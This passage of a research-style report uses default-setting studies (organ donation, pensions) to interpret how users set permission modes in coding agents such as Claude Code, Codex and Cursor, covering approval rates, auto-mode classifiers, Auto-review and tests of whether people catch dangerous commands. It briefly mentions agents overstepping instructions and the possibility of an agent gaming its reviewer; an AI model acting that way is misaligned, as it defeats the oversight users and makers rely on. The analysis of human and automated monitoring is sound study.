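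Nobody in the experiment became a donor, so the 79% may not show that most participants wanted to donate and that the opt-in default had hidden it. Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, repeated part of the experiment with real consequences. They connected their software to the Massachusetts donor registry, so participants who said yes left the study as registered donors. Of 1,043 participants, 377 were not registered at the start. A random half of the sample got a box to tick if they wanted to register, and the rest had to answer yes or no.

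Requiring a yes or no answer did not raise registration, which was 2 to 4 points lower in the yes/no group, a difference well within chance. The hypothetical experiment had found a gain of 37 points. Kessler and Roth also found no effect in records from California, New York and Hawaii, which had changed the wording of the question on their forms. They did not test an opt-out default, which US law does not allow, so their results neither support nor contradict the 82% figure. Many of the 377 had presumably passed up earlier chances to register when they got a driving licence, which would make them harder to persuade than Johnson and Goldstein's participants. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to treat agent users' answers about which mode they would choose as evidence of how they behave.

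Asking again had a larger effect than changing the wording. Of the unregistered participants, 27.1% registered during the study, while fewer than 1% of registered donors withdrew. Claude Code can offer auto mode in Manual mode's prompts, and a busy user may see that offer many times. A user with a 2% chance of accepting each offer would have a 64% chance of having switched after 50 offers. Repeated offers in one direction would therefore raise the auto-approve share even if no single offer was persuasive.

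### From registration to donation

The gap is even larger in real registers than in the experiment. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) cites Johnson and Goldstein's comparison of 11 European countries. About 98% of people counted as consenting in the seven opt-out countries, compared with about 15% in the four opt-in countries. Several governments have since changed their laws, hoping to get more organs.

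Dallacker and colleagues studied actual donations in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, five countries that switched to opt-out. Donations rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the law, and they found no additional increase from the switch. They estimated that it lowered the odds of donation by 1.7%, with a range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. Of the 39 opt-out countries they identified, only these five had usable data from both before and after a real change of practice.

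*Does implementing opt-out solve the organ shortage problem* (2025) reaches a more favourable result for Argentina and Wales, two of the same countries. It compares each with a synthetic counterpart built from countries that kept their laws, and finds that opt-out substantially raised donation rates in both. Dallacker and colleagues mainly measure each country against its own earlier trend, and their headline figure is an average over five countries, which could hide gains in two of them. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019), in *Does changing defaults save lives*, argue that presumed consent is one factor among many, and that hospitals also need the staff and facilities to recover and transplant organs. Spain adopted an opt-out system in 1979, but its donation rate began to rise only ten years later, after it had built a network of transplant coordinators.

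Whichever estimate is right, donation rates differ far less than registration rates, which differ by more than 80 percentage points. The main reason is that doctors in many countries, including Chile, Sweden and Wales, need the consent of the next of kin. The default then matters only if neither the dead person nor the relatives have stated a preference. Dallacker and colleagues cite an analysis that estimates the gain from switching to opt-out at between 0% and 5% when hospitals honour the family's wishes.

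Relatives also seem to give less weight to a default registration. In experiments, they saw the wish to donate as weaker and more ambiguous under an opt-out system than when the person had actively signed up. *England's organ donation law*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, likewise reports that many people take presumed consent to mean less commitment than an explicit decision to opt in. This inference is sensible, and it applies equally to a user who is in auto mode because it is the product's default.

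Like a donor register, the auto-approve share measures status. It is more closely linked to outcomes, though, because changing the mode immediately changes which commands run without human approval. Its link to supervision in a broader sense is looser, since a user in auto mode may still watch the agent work, and a colleague may review the code before it goes into the product. The colleague's role is somewhat like the family's in organ donation, and a default that doubles the auto-approve share could leave the amount of unreviewed code almost unchanged.

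### The average over 58 comparisons

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, with 73,675 participants. On average, the opt-out default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 comparisons where people chose one option or the other, the increase averaged 27 percentage points, a little over half the increase Madrian and Shea found.

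The interval describes uncertainty about the average effect. A new case could fall well outside it, because individual results vary widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, 10 showed no clear effect, and 2 showed an effect in the opposite direction. White and colleagues put the range at −0.5 to 2 standard deviations. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation.

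To explain why the effect of defaults varies between studies, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how strongly each study's design involved ease, endorsement and endowment. Defaults worked better where the design involved endorsement or endowment, while ease made no measurable difference. Defaults also worked better in consumer choices and less well in environmental ones. Together, these factors left most of the variation unexplained.

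The result on ease is weak evidence because the ratings were rough and few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Outside experiments, the difficulty can vary a great deal. Chile at first let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. The success of the simplified pension form is another reason not to conclude from the meta-analysis that friction is unimportant.

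Defaults may affect consumer choices more strongly because people care less about these choices. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist magazine article by the team behind the meta-analysis, gives search engines as an example. Few people have strong feelings about which one they use, and Google has paid Apple and Mozilla billions of dollars to be the default in their browsers. Many agent users probably treat the permission mode similarly, thinking about it only when it gets in the way.

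White and colleagues add that a default's effect depends on how long people take to decide. In their experiments, participants chose whether to give a small payment to charity, in some cases within two seconds. Defaults had a clear effect on quick decisions and little or none on slower ones. They also list earlier studies of slow decisions in which people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. In one, 52% of parents agreed to vaccinate their sons against human papillomavirus when vaccination was the default, compared with 75% when it was not. Madrian and Shea's study does not fit this pattern, since the employees had months to decide and the default still had a very large effect.

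There is also a dispute about whether the published record can be trusted, because striking results are easier to publish than null ones, which would inflate any average of published studies. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this by checking whether small studies, whose results should scatter evenly around the average, were missing on one side. They found signs of eight missing studies, but filling them in raised the average to 0.80 instead of lowering it. They attribute this to researchers not bothering to report yet another strong default effect. They found no significant imbalance in a second test, but advise caution about that test because the studies vary so much.

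Evidence on nudges in general points the other way. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves all the options open. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), whose results Choi and colleagues report, compared nudges run by government teams with nudges published in academic journals. The government nudges had smaller effects, and publication bias explained 60% to 70% of the difference. The comparison excluded nudges that change a default, so it gives reason to suspect bias in default studies but doesn't estimate how large that bias is. The natural experiments in pensions are less exposed to this problem but not free of it. Choi and colleagues found some of their cases by looking for sudden jumps in the number of employees at one contribution rate, and they acknowledge that this method could miss policies that had little effect.

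### How far the analogy holds

A programmer in Manual mode has much less room for inattention and procrastination than a new employee choosing a pension, because every prompt reminds her of her setting. The employee may think about her pension once and learn decades later whether she chose well. Suppose that each prompt takes the programmer five seconds and that she values her time at $60 an hour. At 24 prompts an hour, the rate in the previous section's example, Manual mode costs her $2 for each hour the agent works. Even if switching cost as much as Choukhmane's $250, the prompts would cost her that much after 125 hours. If switching costs $5, which seems more realistic for a setting in a program she already has open, it would take two and a half hours. A heavy user who is still in Manual mode after a year therefore probably wants to be, or has an employer who insists on it.

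The argument does not hold for an auto default, because the few prompts in auto mode hardly remind users of the setting and take almost no effort to answer. Frequent use should quickly weaken the effect of a manual default but do much less to weaken that of an auto default.

Quick feedback has a similar bias. Someone who lets an agent run for an afternoon learns whether it wastes time or breaks the tests, but very little about rare disasters. If one action in 10,000 does serious damage, about 90% of users will see no damage in their first 1,000 actions. Most people will have a good experience with auto mode whether or not they would accept the risk if they knew it, so feedback will lead people to leave Manual mode more often than to return to it.

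Expertise should weaken the effect of defaults, but probably not remove it. In Madrian and Shea's data, automatic enrolment raised participation by 67 percentage points in the lowest pay group and 27 in the highest, assuming the same pay groups were at the top and bottom before and after the change. Pay is a poor proxy for expertise, but the result suggests that people with more reason to decide for themselves still follow defaults in large numbers. Experts may also be more suspicious, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever set them. An agent's maker has a commercial interest in how people use the agent, which an employer choosing a pension default mostly lacks.

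Other differences give no reason to expect a smaller effect. Changing a permission mode takes little effort, but so did changing the answer in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment. Users could be more inclined than pension savers to take the default as a recommendation, because the maker knows much more about the product than they do. Agent users also tend to encounter the setting in the middle of other work and decide in seconds, and White and colleagues found defaults most effective under those conditions.

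The pension studies are least informative about what happens when a maker changes the default for existing users. The company in Madrian and Shea's study and the nine companies in Choi and colleagues' study applied the new default only to new employees. An agent maker, by contrast, can move someone who has spent a year in Manual mode to auto mode overnight. She may switch straight back if she feels she is losing a safeguard. If she never noticed the setting, she may not find out until the agent pushes a change she would have stopped.

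## Shipped settings in agent products, and how many users change them

In June 2026, when Claude Code still started in Manual mode, most of its users had loosened that mode in at least one way. Judging the strength of the default from this requires knowing how much effort the change took and who made it, because some employers set the mode for their whole staff.

### What Claude Code, Codex and Cursor ship with

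The default settings below come from Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026), and Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, which announced the sandbox in version 2.0 of the editor.

| Product and date | What needs the user's approval | Sandbox | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive session, November 2026 | Very little: in auto mode a classifier checks actions and blocks risky ones | Off until the user turns it on (September 2026) | Key press, start-up flag or settings file |
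| Claude Code, started by a script, November 2026 | Most edits, commands and network requests, which fail because nobody is there to approve them | Off until the user turns it on (September 2026) | Allow rules or start-up flag |
| Codex, folder under version control, June 2026 | Edits outside the project folder, network access | On | Menu, start-up flag or configuration file |
| Codex, any other folder, June 2026 | All edits, commands and network access | On, read-only | Menu, start-up flag or configuration file |
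| Cursor 2.0, individual plans on macOS | Anything outside the sandbox, including network access | On | Agent settings menu |

Codex still had the same default sandbox and approval policy at the end of August, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a practitioner's guide. Cursor extended its sandbox to Linux and Windows by February 2026.

A product can have several defaults at once. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in September 2026 Claude Code started in auto mode for people on the Pro, Max and Team plans and in Manual mode for companies on the Enterprise plan. In a comparison that month, individual subscribers would have appeared far more willing than large companies to let the agent run, even if both groups felt the same about it. Sessions that could not fetch certain settings from Anthropic's servers also started in Manual mode. Turning off usage reporting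 can prevent sessions from fetching those settings, so some of the people who started in Manual mode for this reason were probably missing from the usage data.

Cursor, like Codex, asks only about actions that would leave the sandbox, which can remove most prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative count from Codex use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have prompted the user under the default settings, or about one in 14. With Auto-review switched on, a second agent judged those 720 requests, and only three ended with Codex stopping to ask the user. The setting alone changed the number of stops by a factor of 240. (The ratio will differ elsewhere, since it depends on the work and on how the sandbox is set up.)

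### Caps on steps and time

A maker can also ship an agent with a cap on how many steps it can take, or how long it can work, before stopping. Such a cap hardly affects the average run but can determine the length of the longest ones.

The agent in the earlier example works without prompts, stops at constant rates and runs for 10 minutes on average. If the maker adds a 30-minute cap, only one run in 20 reaches it, and the average falls to 9.5 minutes. The 99.9th percentile falls from 69 minutes to 30. If the maker later raises the cap to an hour, the 99.9th percentile doubles to 60 minutes, although neither the model nor what users want has changed. If a user tells the agent to carry on after hitting the cap, the job gets done, but the log records it as two runs.

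A cap on steps can also make a faster model look less autonomous when autonomy is measured by run time. With a limit of 200 steps, an agent that takes six seconds per step can run for 20 minutes, while one that takes three seconds per step can run for only 10.

Claude Code has a related limit in auto mode, where it goes back to prompting the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Users cannot change either number. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. If the classifier blocked 1% of actions, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 2,000 actions, so the 20-block limit would mostly affect very long sessions. Codex's Auto-review also stops a run after repeated refusals, which Trębacz and colleagues say makes it harder for the agent to game the reviewer.

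### What it takes to change a setting

Users can change settings most easily from the permission prompt. Anthropic's documentation shows a prompt for running a project's tests, with four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for that command; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. The second and third answers reduce the number of future prompts. Answering no applies only to this one command, and none of the answers makes the settings stricter.

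In Claude Code, an approval given with "Don't ask again" can last much longer than users may expect. For a shell command, this normally saves an allow rule that covers every later session in the same code repository. If the agent has chained several commands together, one click can save up to five rules. Approval for file edits expires when the session ends.

The next easiest change is a key press. In Claude Code's terminal version, Shift+Tab switches to the next permission mode without asking for confirmation. Getting from auto mode to the stricter Manual mode takes one press, but getting back normally takes three, because the cycle passes through a mode that accepts file edits and one in which the agent only plans. The key press affects only the current session, so a user who wants every session to start in Manual mode has to edit a settings file.

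Users can also change modes while doing something else, such as approving a plan. When Claude Code finishes a plan, it prompts the user for approval, and the first option normally approves the plan and continues in auto mode. A user who likes the plan but wants to check each edit has to choose the second option.

Some start-up flags for the most permissive modes have a warning in their names, such as Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and Codex's `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`. Typing the extra word takes only a second or so, so the name probably deters people mainly because they take it as the maker's advice against the option, which is the endorsement effect in reverse. Codex weakens the warning and reduces the typing from 42 characters to 6 by accepting `--yolo` as a synonym. Claude Code users can avoid the warning by starting the program with `--permission-mode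 bypassPermissions`. Anyone can also save such a flag in a script so that they don't have to type it again.

In the ChatGPT desktop app, which includes Codex, users must enable Auto-review and full access in the general settings before either appears in the permissions menu, according to OpenAI's documentation of September 2026. Someone who only opens the menu may therefore not know that these modes exist. Enabling a mode adds it to the menu but does not select it.

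Precise permissions take the most work. The blog post *Stop asking me* (2026) describes lists of more than 80 kinds of command that Claude Code could run without asking. The prompts kept coming because the agent often joined several commands into one line, and the post reports that the allow rules did not match the combined line. After a week of testing, it concludes that the approach didn't work. By October, according to Anthropic, Claude Code was checking each part of such a line separately, though it still prompted unless every part was allowed.

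That is one person's experience, but it suggests why people write rules that are much too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets the agent run almost any program it can write. One configuration file let the agent start a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals. Cursor cited the same habit among its users as a reason for building a sandbox instead of a more detailed list of permissions. If people write broad rules because narrow ones can take a week to get right, the breadth of a rule is weak evidence of how much its author trusts the agent.

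Sometimes a user tries to change a setting and fails without noticing. Claude Code ignores an instruction to start in auto mode if the instruction is in a project's settings file instead of the user's own. Anthropic warns that a session may then start in Manual mode "with no error". An analyst would count that user as having accepted Manual mode.

### When the effort changes and the default does not

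Makers also change how hard it is to leave a default. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced Anthropic's auto mode in March 2026, when terminal users had to start the program with a special flag before they could select it. Anthropic made the mode generally available on 10 July. Manual mode was the default throughout, but switching to auto mode became easier, so the auto-approve share could have risen between March and July even if users' opinion of the agent hadn't changed.

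Codex made a similar change on 7 August. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes a new flag, `--approve-for-me`, that hands approvals to the Auto-review agent. Users no longer had to edit a configuration file to do this.

OpenAI also removed both a permissive option and a strict one. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* reports that many people's scripts had used a shortcut called `--full-auto`, which let the agent work in the sandbox without prompts. OpenAI first discouraged the shortcut and then removed it, so the same behaviour now takes two longer flags. On 20 August, OpenAI retired a strict policy called `untrusted`, under which Codex asked before running commands that could change anything. Sessions set up with that policy now fail to start. The suggested replacement is the default, under which Codex asks only before leaving the sandbox. Users who had deliberately chosen more prompts must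 either write their own rules to restore some of those prompts or use the default, where they look the same in a usage log as people who never opened the settings.

### Settings that an employer chooses

Garner Health, a US healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February 2026. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that before auto mode, maintaining the lists of approved commands was tedious, and the lists often failed on chained commands. The company then made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through managed settings, which an administrator controls and which override employees' own settings.

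Suppose a product has 10,000 users, 25% of them on auto-approve, and one employer switches all 550 of its users to that setting. If its employees previously used auto-approve at the same rate as everyone else, the overall share rises to 29%, although no user chose to change. A usage log would show up to 550 people on auto-approve, but their settings reflect a single decision by their employer. Larger employers would have larger effects, and readers can't correct for them if the product's maker publishes only the total.

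Anthropic explains that when an administrator sets the starting mode for staff, employees can still switch during a session. Administrators can use separate settings to remove auto mode or bypassPermissions from the menu. As far as Anthropic's account shows, auto mode was a default at Garner that employees could still change, and Vorwerck reports that "most" of the platform engineering manager's colleagues use it in every session. They may well like it, but their use of it is poor evidence of what they would have picked, for the same reasons that automatically enrolled employees' pension contributions are.

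Engineers who do switch give better evidence. Vorwerck describes one at Gusto, a software company, who normally works in auto mode but checks each command himself when the agent works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all the code he writes but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Both have evidently considered what could go wrong in each kind of work. A figure that sorted people into auto users and manual users would not show that their choices depend on the task.

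An employer's settings can affect published usage figures. Trębacz and colleagues report that by April 2026 most of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) used in the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI came from Auto-review mode, and they say this increases their confidence in offering it more widely. But OpenAI's published configuration for its own use of Codex turns Auto-review on and permits only the two sandboxed modes, ruling out full access. If that configuration already applied to most staff in April, that usage reflects the company's choice at least as much as the engineers'.

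Universities and laboratories can also configure agents for their users. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives scientists five coding agents, already installed and configured.

### The June 2026 figures

Anthropic published three figures on how Claude Code's users changed their settings while Manual mode was the default. Each measures something different, as do the figures from Cursor and OpenAI.

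| Share | Of what | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | Active command-line users of Claude Code, June 2026 | Had manually created an allow rule for shell commands |
| 62% | Users of Claude Code, June 2026 | Had used bypassPermissions mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command |
| 25% | Interactive Claude Code sessions, June 2026 | Started in bypassPermissions mode |
| One third | Cursor requests on supported platforms, February 2026 | Ran in the sandbox |
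| A majority | Tokens used in the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, April 2026 | Came from Auto-review mode |

The allow rules were often very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a general-purpose language such as Python, which amounts to much the same thing. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one that removed most of the protection. In the second, about half of them had, or roughly a quarter of active command-line users. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, so the June figure had not levelled off. Some growth was to be expected, because a user who has once created a rule counts from then on.

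The 62% includes both people who had clicked "don't ask again" and people who had used bypassPermissions. One user may have clicked "don't ask again" only for a command that runs tests and still approve everything else by hand, while another may have turned off nearly every check. At most 38% had left Manual mode unchanged, because that is the share who had done neither, and some of them will have written rules by hand or used another mode.

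The 25% counts sessions, so people who start many sessions weigh heavily in it. Suppose 10 of 100 users always work in bypassPermissions mode and start 30 sessions a month each, while the other 90 never use it and start 10. A quarter of all sessions are then in bypassPermissions mode, although only a tenth of users chose it. Real differences can be larger. Vorwerck mentions a Gusto engineer who had started 2,425 sessions between December and early August. (He mostly used auto mode, so he is an example of how unevenly sessions are spread and not of the 25%.)

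Cursor's figure counts requests and hardly measures users' choices. Haugland says that Cursor released the sandbox gradually. According to the version 2.0 announcement, Team and Enterprise users did not have it at first, and some models did not support it. The two-thirds of requests outside the sandbox therefore include an unknown number from people who could not use it, and probably some from people who had tried it and turned it off. In *Deep dive on sandbox*, on Cursor's forum, a user called sergey-ltk says he prefers a list of allowed commands because the sandbox makes commands fail, which confuses the model and ends in a request for approval anyway.

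### Weak default, or a default that produces its own overrides?

One reading of the June figures is that Manual mode had little influence on users. At least 62% had acted against it in some way, even though the user base had doubled early in the year and so included many people with only a few months' experience. By comparison, only 37% of employees who had to sign up for the US pension plan described earlier had done so after 3 to 15 months. The higher figure for Manual mode fits the earlier argument that a manual default loses its effect quickly under heavy use.

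The sessions in bypassPermissions mode are the best evidence for this view. When a session starts in that mode, the user has not yet seen a permission prompt in it, so the choice is not a reflex response to one. Someone has to turn the mode on, with a start-up flag or in a settings file, and Anthropic advises against using it outside isolated environments.

But many of the overrides would not exist without the default. A user can click "don't ask again" only if the product has shown her a prompt. At 24 prompts an hour, the rate in the earlier example, she sees 240 in ten hours of agent work. If she picked that answer once in every 200 prompts on average, she would have a 70% chance of picking it at least once in those ten hours, which would put her among the 62%. Had the product shipped in auto mode, the same person would have seen few prompts and probably saved no rule. The count of overrides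 would have fallen sharply, and someone reading it might have concluded that users were happier with the default settings.

A user who clicks "don't ask again" may have kept Manual mode on purpose and used rules to remove the prompts that wasted her time. In that case, the override is a sign that the default suited her once she had adjusted it.

Even the 25% partly reflects what Anthropic offered at the time. In June, auto mode was not yet generally available, so some people who wanted fewer interruptions had few alternatives to bypassPermissions. Anthropic says Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. Engineers like these would have counted as trusting the agent with everything, although they wanted fewer questions and some protection.

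The second reading seems right about the 62%, and the first seems right about much of the 25%. Manual mode did not stop determined users from leaving it. It is much less clear how many of the rest were content with it. Anthropic could learn more by splitting the 62% into people who had used bypassPermissions and people who had only clicked "don't ask again". If many had used bypassPermissions, the manual default was weak. If most had only clicked "don't ask again", most users were still in manual mode, with some of the prompts removed.

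## Experiments and surveys: what an approval says about trust

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they approved 93% in March 2026, and by August Anthropic reported a figure of 97%. When the agent presents a plan for a task and asks whether to go ahead, users reject 39% of plans, compared with only 3% of permission prompts.

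If Anthropic calculated both approval rates in the same way, the share of refusals more than halved in five months. The company gives no reason for the change. The agent may have proposed better commands, or users may have read less of what they approved. The mix of prompts may also have changed, which can change the rate even if users' judgement stays the same. Auto mode, introduced in March, also removed some users from the count.

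### Why people say yes

Anthropic attributes the 97% approval rate largely to habit. It infers that many users approve commands without reviewing each one, a problem it called "approval fatigue" in March. But it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, users could read every prompt carefully and still approve almost all of them.

Yes may also be the answer that takes the least effort. It takes one key press and gets the agent moving again, while a user who answers no may have to explain what she wants instead. If she doesn't answer, the agent waits and no work gets done. A user with no opinion about a command will therefore tend to choose yes, which makes it work like a second default even though she has to select it. The first is the permission mode, which determines whether she gets a prompt.

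Users reject 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything Claude Code asks, even though approval is also the first option for a plan. Anthropic takes this rate as a sign that users examine plans more closely than prompts. But a plan covers many actions. If a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any one action, and her objections are independent, she would object to at least one action in 39% of 16-action plans. She could reach that rate while examining each action no more closely than she examines a prompt.

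Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes give the user much more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine even though approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 incident reports and found uninformative approval prompts in 31. In 80, users had let actions run without prompts, and some reports fell into both groups. Even a clear prompt is sometimes not enough, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out.

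### What the approval rate cannot show

Suppose that 1% of the commands that trigger a prompt are dangerous. The approval rate is then:

*approval rate = 99% × (1 − share of safe commands refused) + 1% × (1 − share of dangerous commands caught)*

If 1% of commands are dangerous, reviewers who approve every safe command and catch every dangerous one have an approval rate of 99.0%. If they catch only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the figure from an experiment described below, they approve 99.9%. With no review, the rate would be 100%, only one percentage point higher than with perfect review.

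| Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 99.0% |
| 13.6% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 97.0% |
| 13.6% | 2.9% | 97.0% |

If 1% of commands are dangerous, an approval rate of 97% means that users must be refusing some safe ones, perhaps because the commands are wasteful or because the user wanted something else. The last two rows show that the approval rate then can't tell us how many dangerous commands users catch, because a small difference in how often they refuse safe commands hides a very large difference in how often they refuse dangerous ones.

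The share of dangerous commands is unknown and depends on the work, but it may be on the order of 1%. In the sample of Codex use at OpenAI described earlier, the Auto-review agent denied 7 of the 720 requests it judged.

Automated reviewers can also combine a very high approval rate with good judgement. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. In Anthropic's test of the classifier behind auto mode, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions and caught 83% of 52 other real actions in which the agent had gone too far. Fifty-two is a small sample, but the classifier clearly doesn't approve actions indiscriminately, even though it approves a larger share of ordinary work than Claude Code's users do.

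### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Testing whether people read permission prompts requires showing them one they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

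Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. At 24 prompts an hour, the rate in the earlier example, a user would see 50 prompts in about two hours of agent work.

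People getting used to saying yes would explain this decline. But Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomized the timing of the swap. If it did not, testers who clicked through quickly may have been overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 prompts, and some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than the effect of repeated prompts.

Habits formed during the session also can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers let the command through even when it came early. These testers may have brought a habit of approving from other work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

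The study doesn't report how often testers refused ordinary prompts, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one. At that rate, they would hardly have been distinguishing between the two after 50 prompts, when they caught 5% of dangerous commands.

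The test conditions could bias the result in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and programmers on a real project would probably be more careful. But people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than usual. Anthropic published the study in its announcement that auto mode would become the default, and the result supports that decision. In March, the company had written that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The case for changing the default therefore depends heavily on most users not being careful, which the study seems to show.

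The 13.6% catch rate shows that skilled people can miss obvious dangers most of the time, though it should not be treated as the rate for ordinary users. Even if programmers working on their own code caught such commands four times as often, they would still approve nearly half of them.

### Prompts before agents

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to something the more often people see it. It differs slightly from fatigue, which comes from the amount of work. Changing how prompts look might reduce habituation, but reducing fatigue requires fewer prompts. Software makers worried about both long before coding agents existed.

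Windows Vista's User Account Control feature asked the user before any program made a change to the system. In *User Account Control*, Fathi gives Microsoft's figures up to August 2008. People using home administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original version and 91% after the first major update. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing the prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi, then a Microsoft vice president, was concerned that users were answering out of habit.

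Microsoft tried both reducing the number of prompts and redesigning them. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%, partly because software makers stopped requesting unnecessary privileges, but people were no more likely to refuse the remaining prompts. With a redesigned prompt, 83% of laboratory participants could explain why they were seeing it. Participants had understood the old prompts very poorly, while users were approving about nine in ten real prompts, so the approval rate gave little indication of this poor understanding.

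Android phones once listed an app's permissions just before installation, and users had to accept all of them or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users in 2011 and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% paid attention to the permissions during a given installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that the permissions existed.

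Anyone who installed an Android app had approved everything on that screen, but later studies that asked about individual requests found that most users objected to some of them. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, recorded how apps on 36 people's phones used their permissions and then interviewed the owners. At least 80% would have liked to prevent at least one request, and on average they considered more than a third of the requests invasive. In a later field study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), participants denied 60% of requests on average, and 95% blocked at least one.

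The same field study tested a system that asks the user the first time an app requests a permission and then reuses the answer. The system made the wrong decision about one time in seven, because people's answers depended on more than the app and the permission. A programmer who clicks "don't ask again" may likewise mean to approve only the current use of the command.

A phone app may ask for someone's location for its maker's benefit, while an agent usually asks to run a command because the user has given it a task. Agent users are therefore likely to refuse less often than phone users, even if they read every prompt.

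### When people do refuse

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found much more careful reviewing than Anthropic did. The participants were 113 Americans from outside the software industry, who supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

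Their answers depended strongly on the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

The group approved about 73% of the actions overall, far below Claude Code's rate, mostly because nobody had asked for 39% of them. If only 1% of the actions had been unrequested, the same people making the same judgements would have approved 93.6%. That is close to Claude Code's rate in March, so even a 93% approval rate is compatible with users blocking most of the actions they should.

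Several things may explain why these participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, each of which described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved. They also saw something questionable every few prompts, which gives people a reason to keep reading. However, some of the unrequested actions were merely presumptuous, so the two catch rates don't measure quite the same thing.

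Yan's study also suggests that earlier settings affect how people answer a prompt. Another group of 35 participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as their rule for each of four kinds of action, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that had set no rules. They were nearly twice as likely to let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

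The second group let through 148 of 245 unrequested actions, or 60%, even when the count includes actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically. The gap therefore isn't explained by who answered the prompts, although people who had chosen "never" got none, which left a more permissive set of people answering. Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment, and this part of the analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is, approval rates from two products with different settings would not be comparable, even for identical commands.

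### What developers report about themselves

Surveys can reach people who use agents on their own projects, but they rely on what those people say they do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and compared how carefully they check an agent's code with how carefully they check its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

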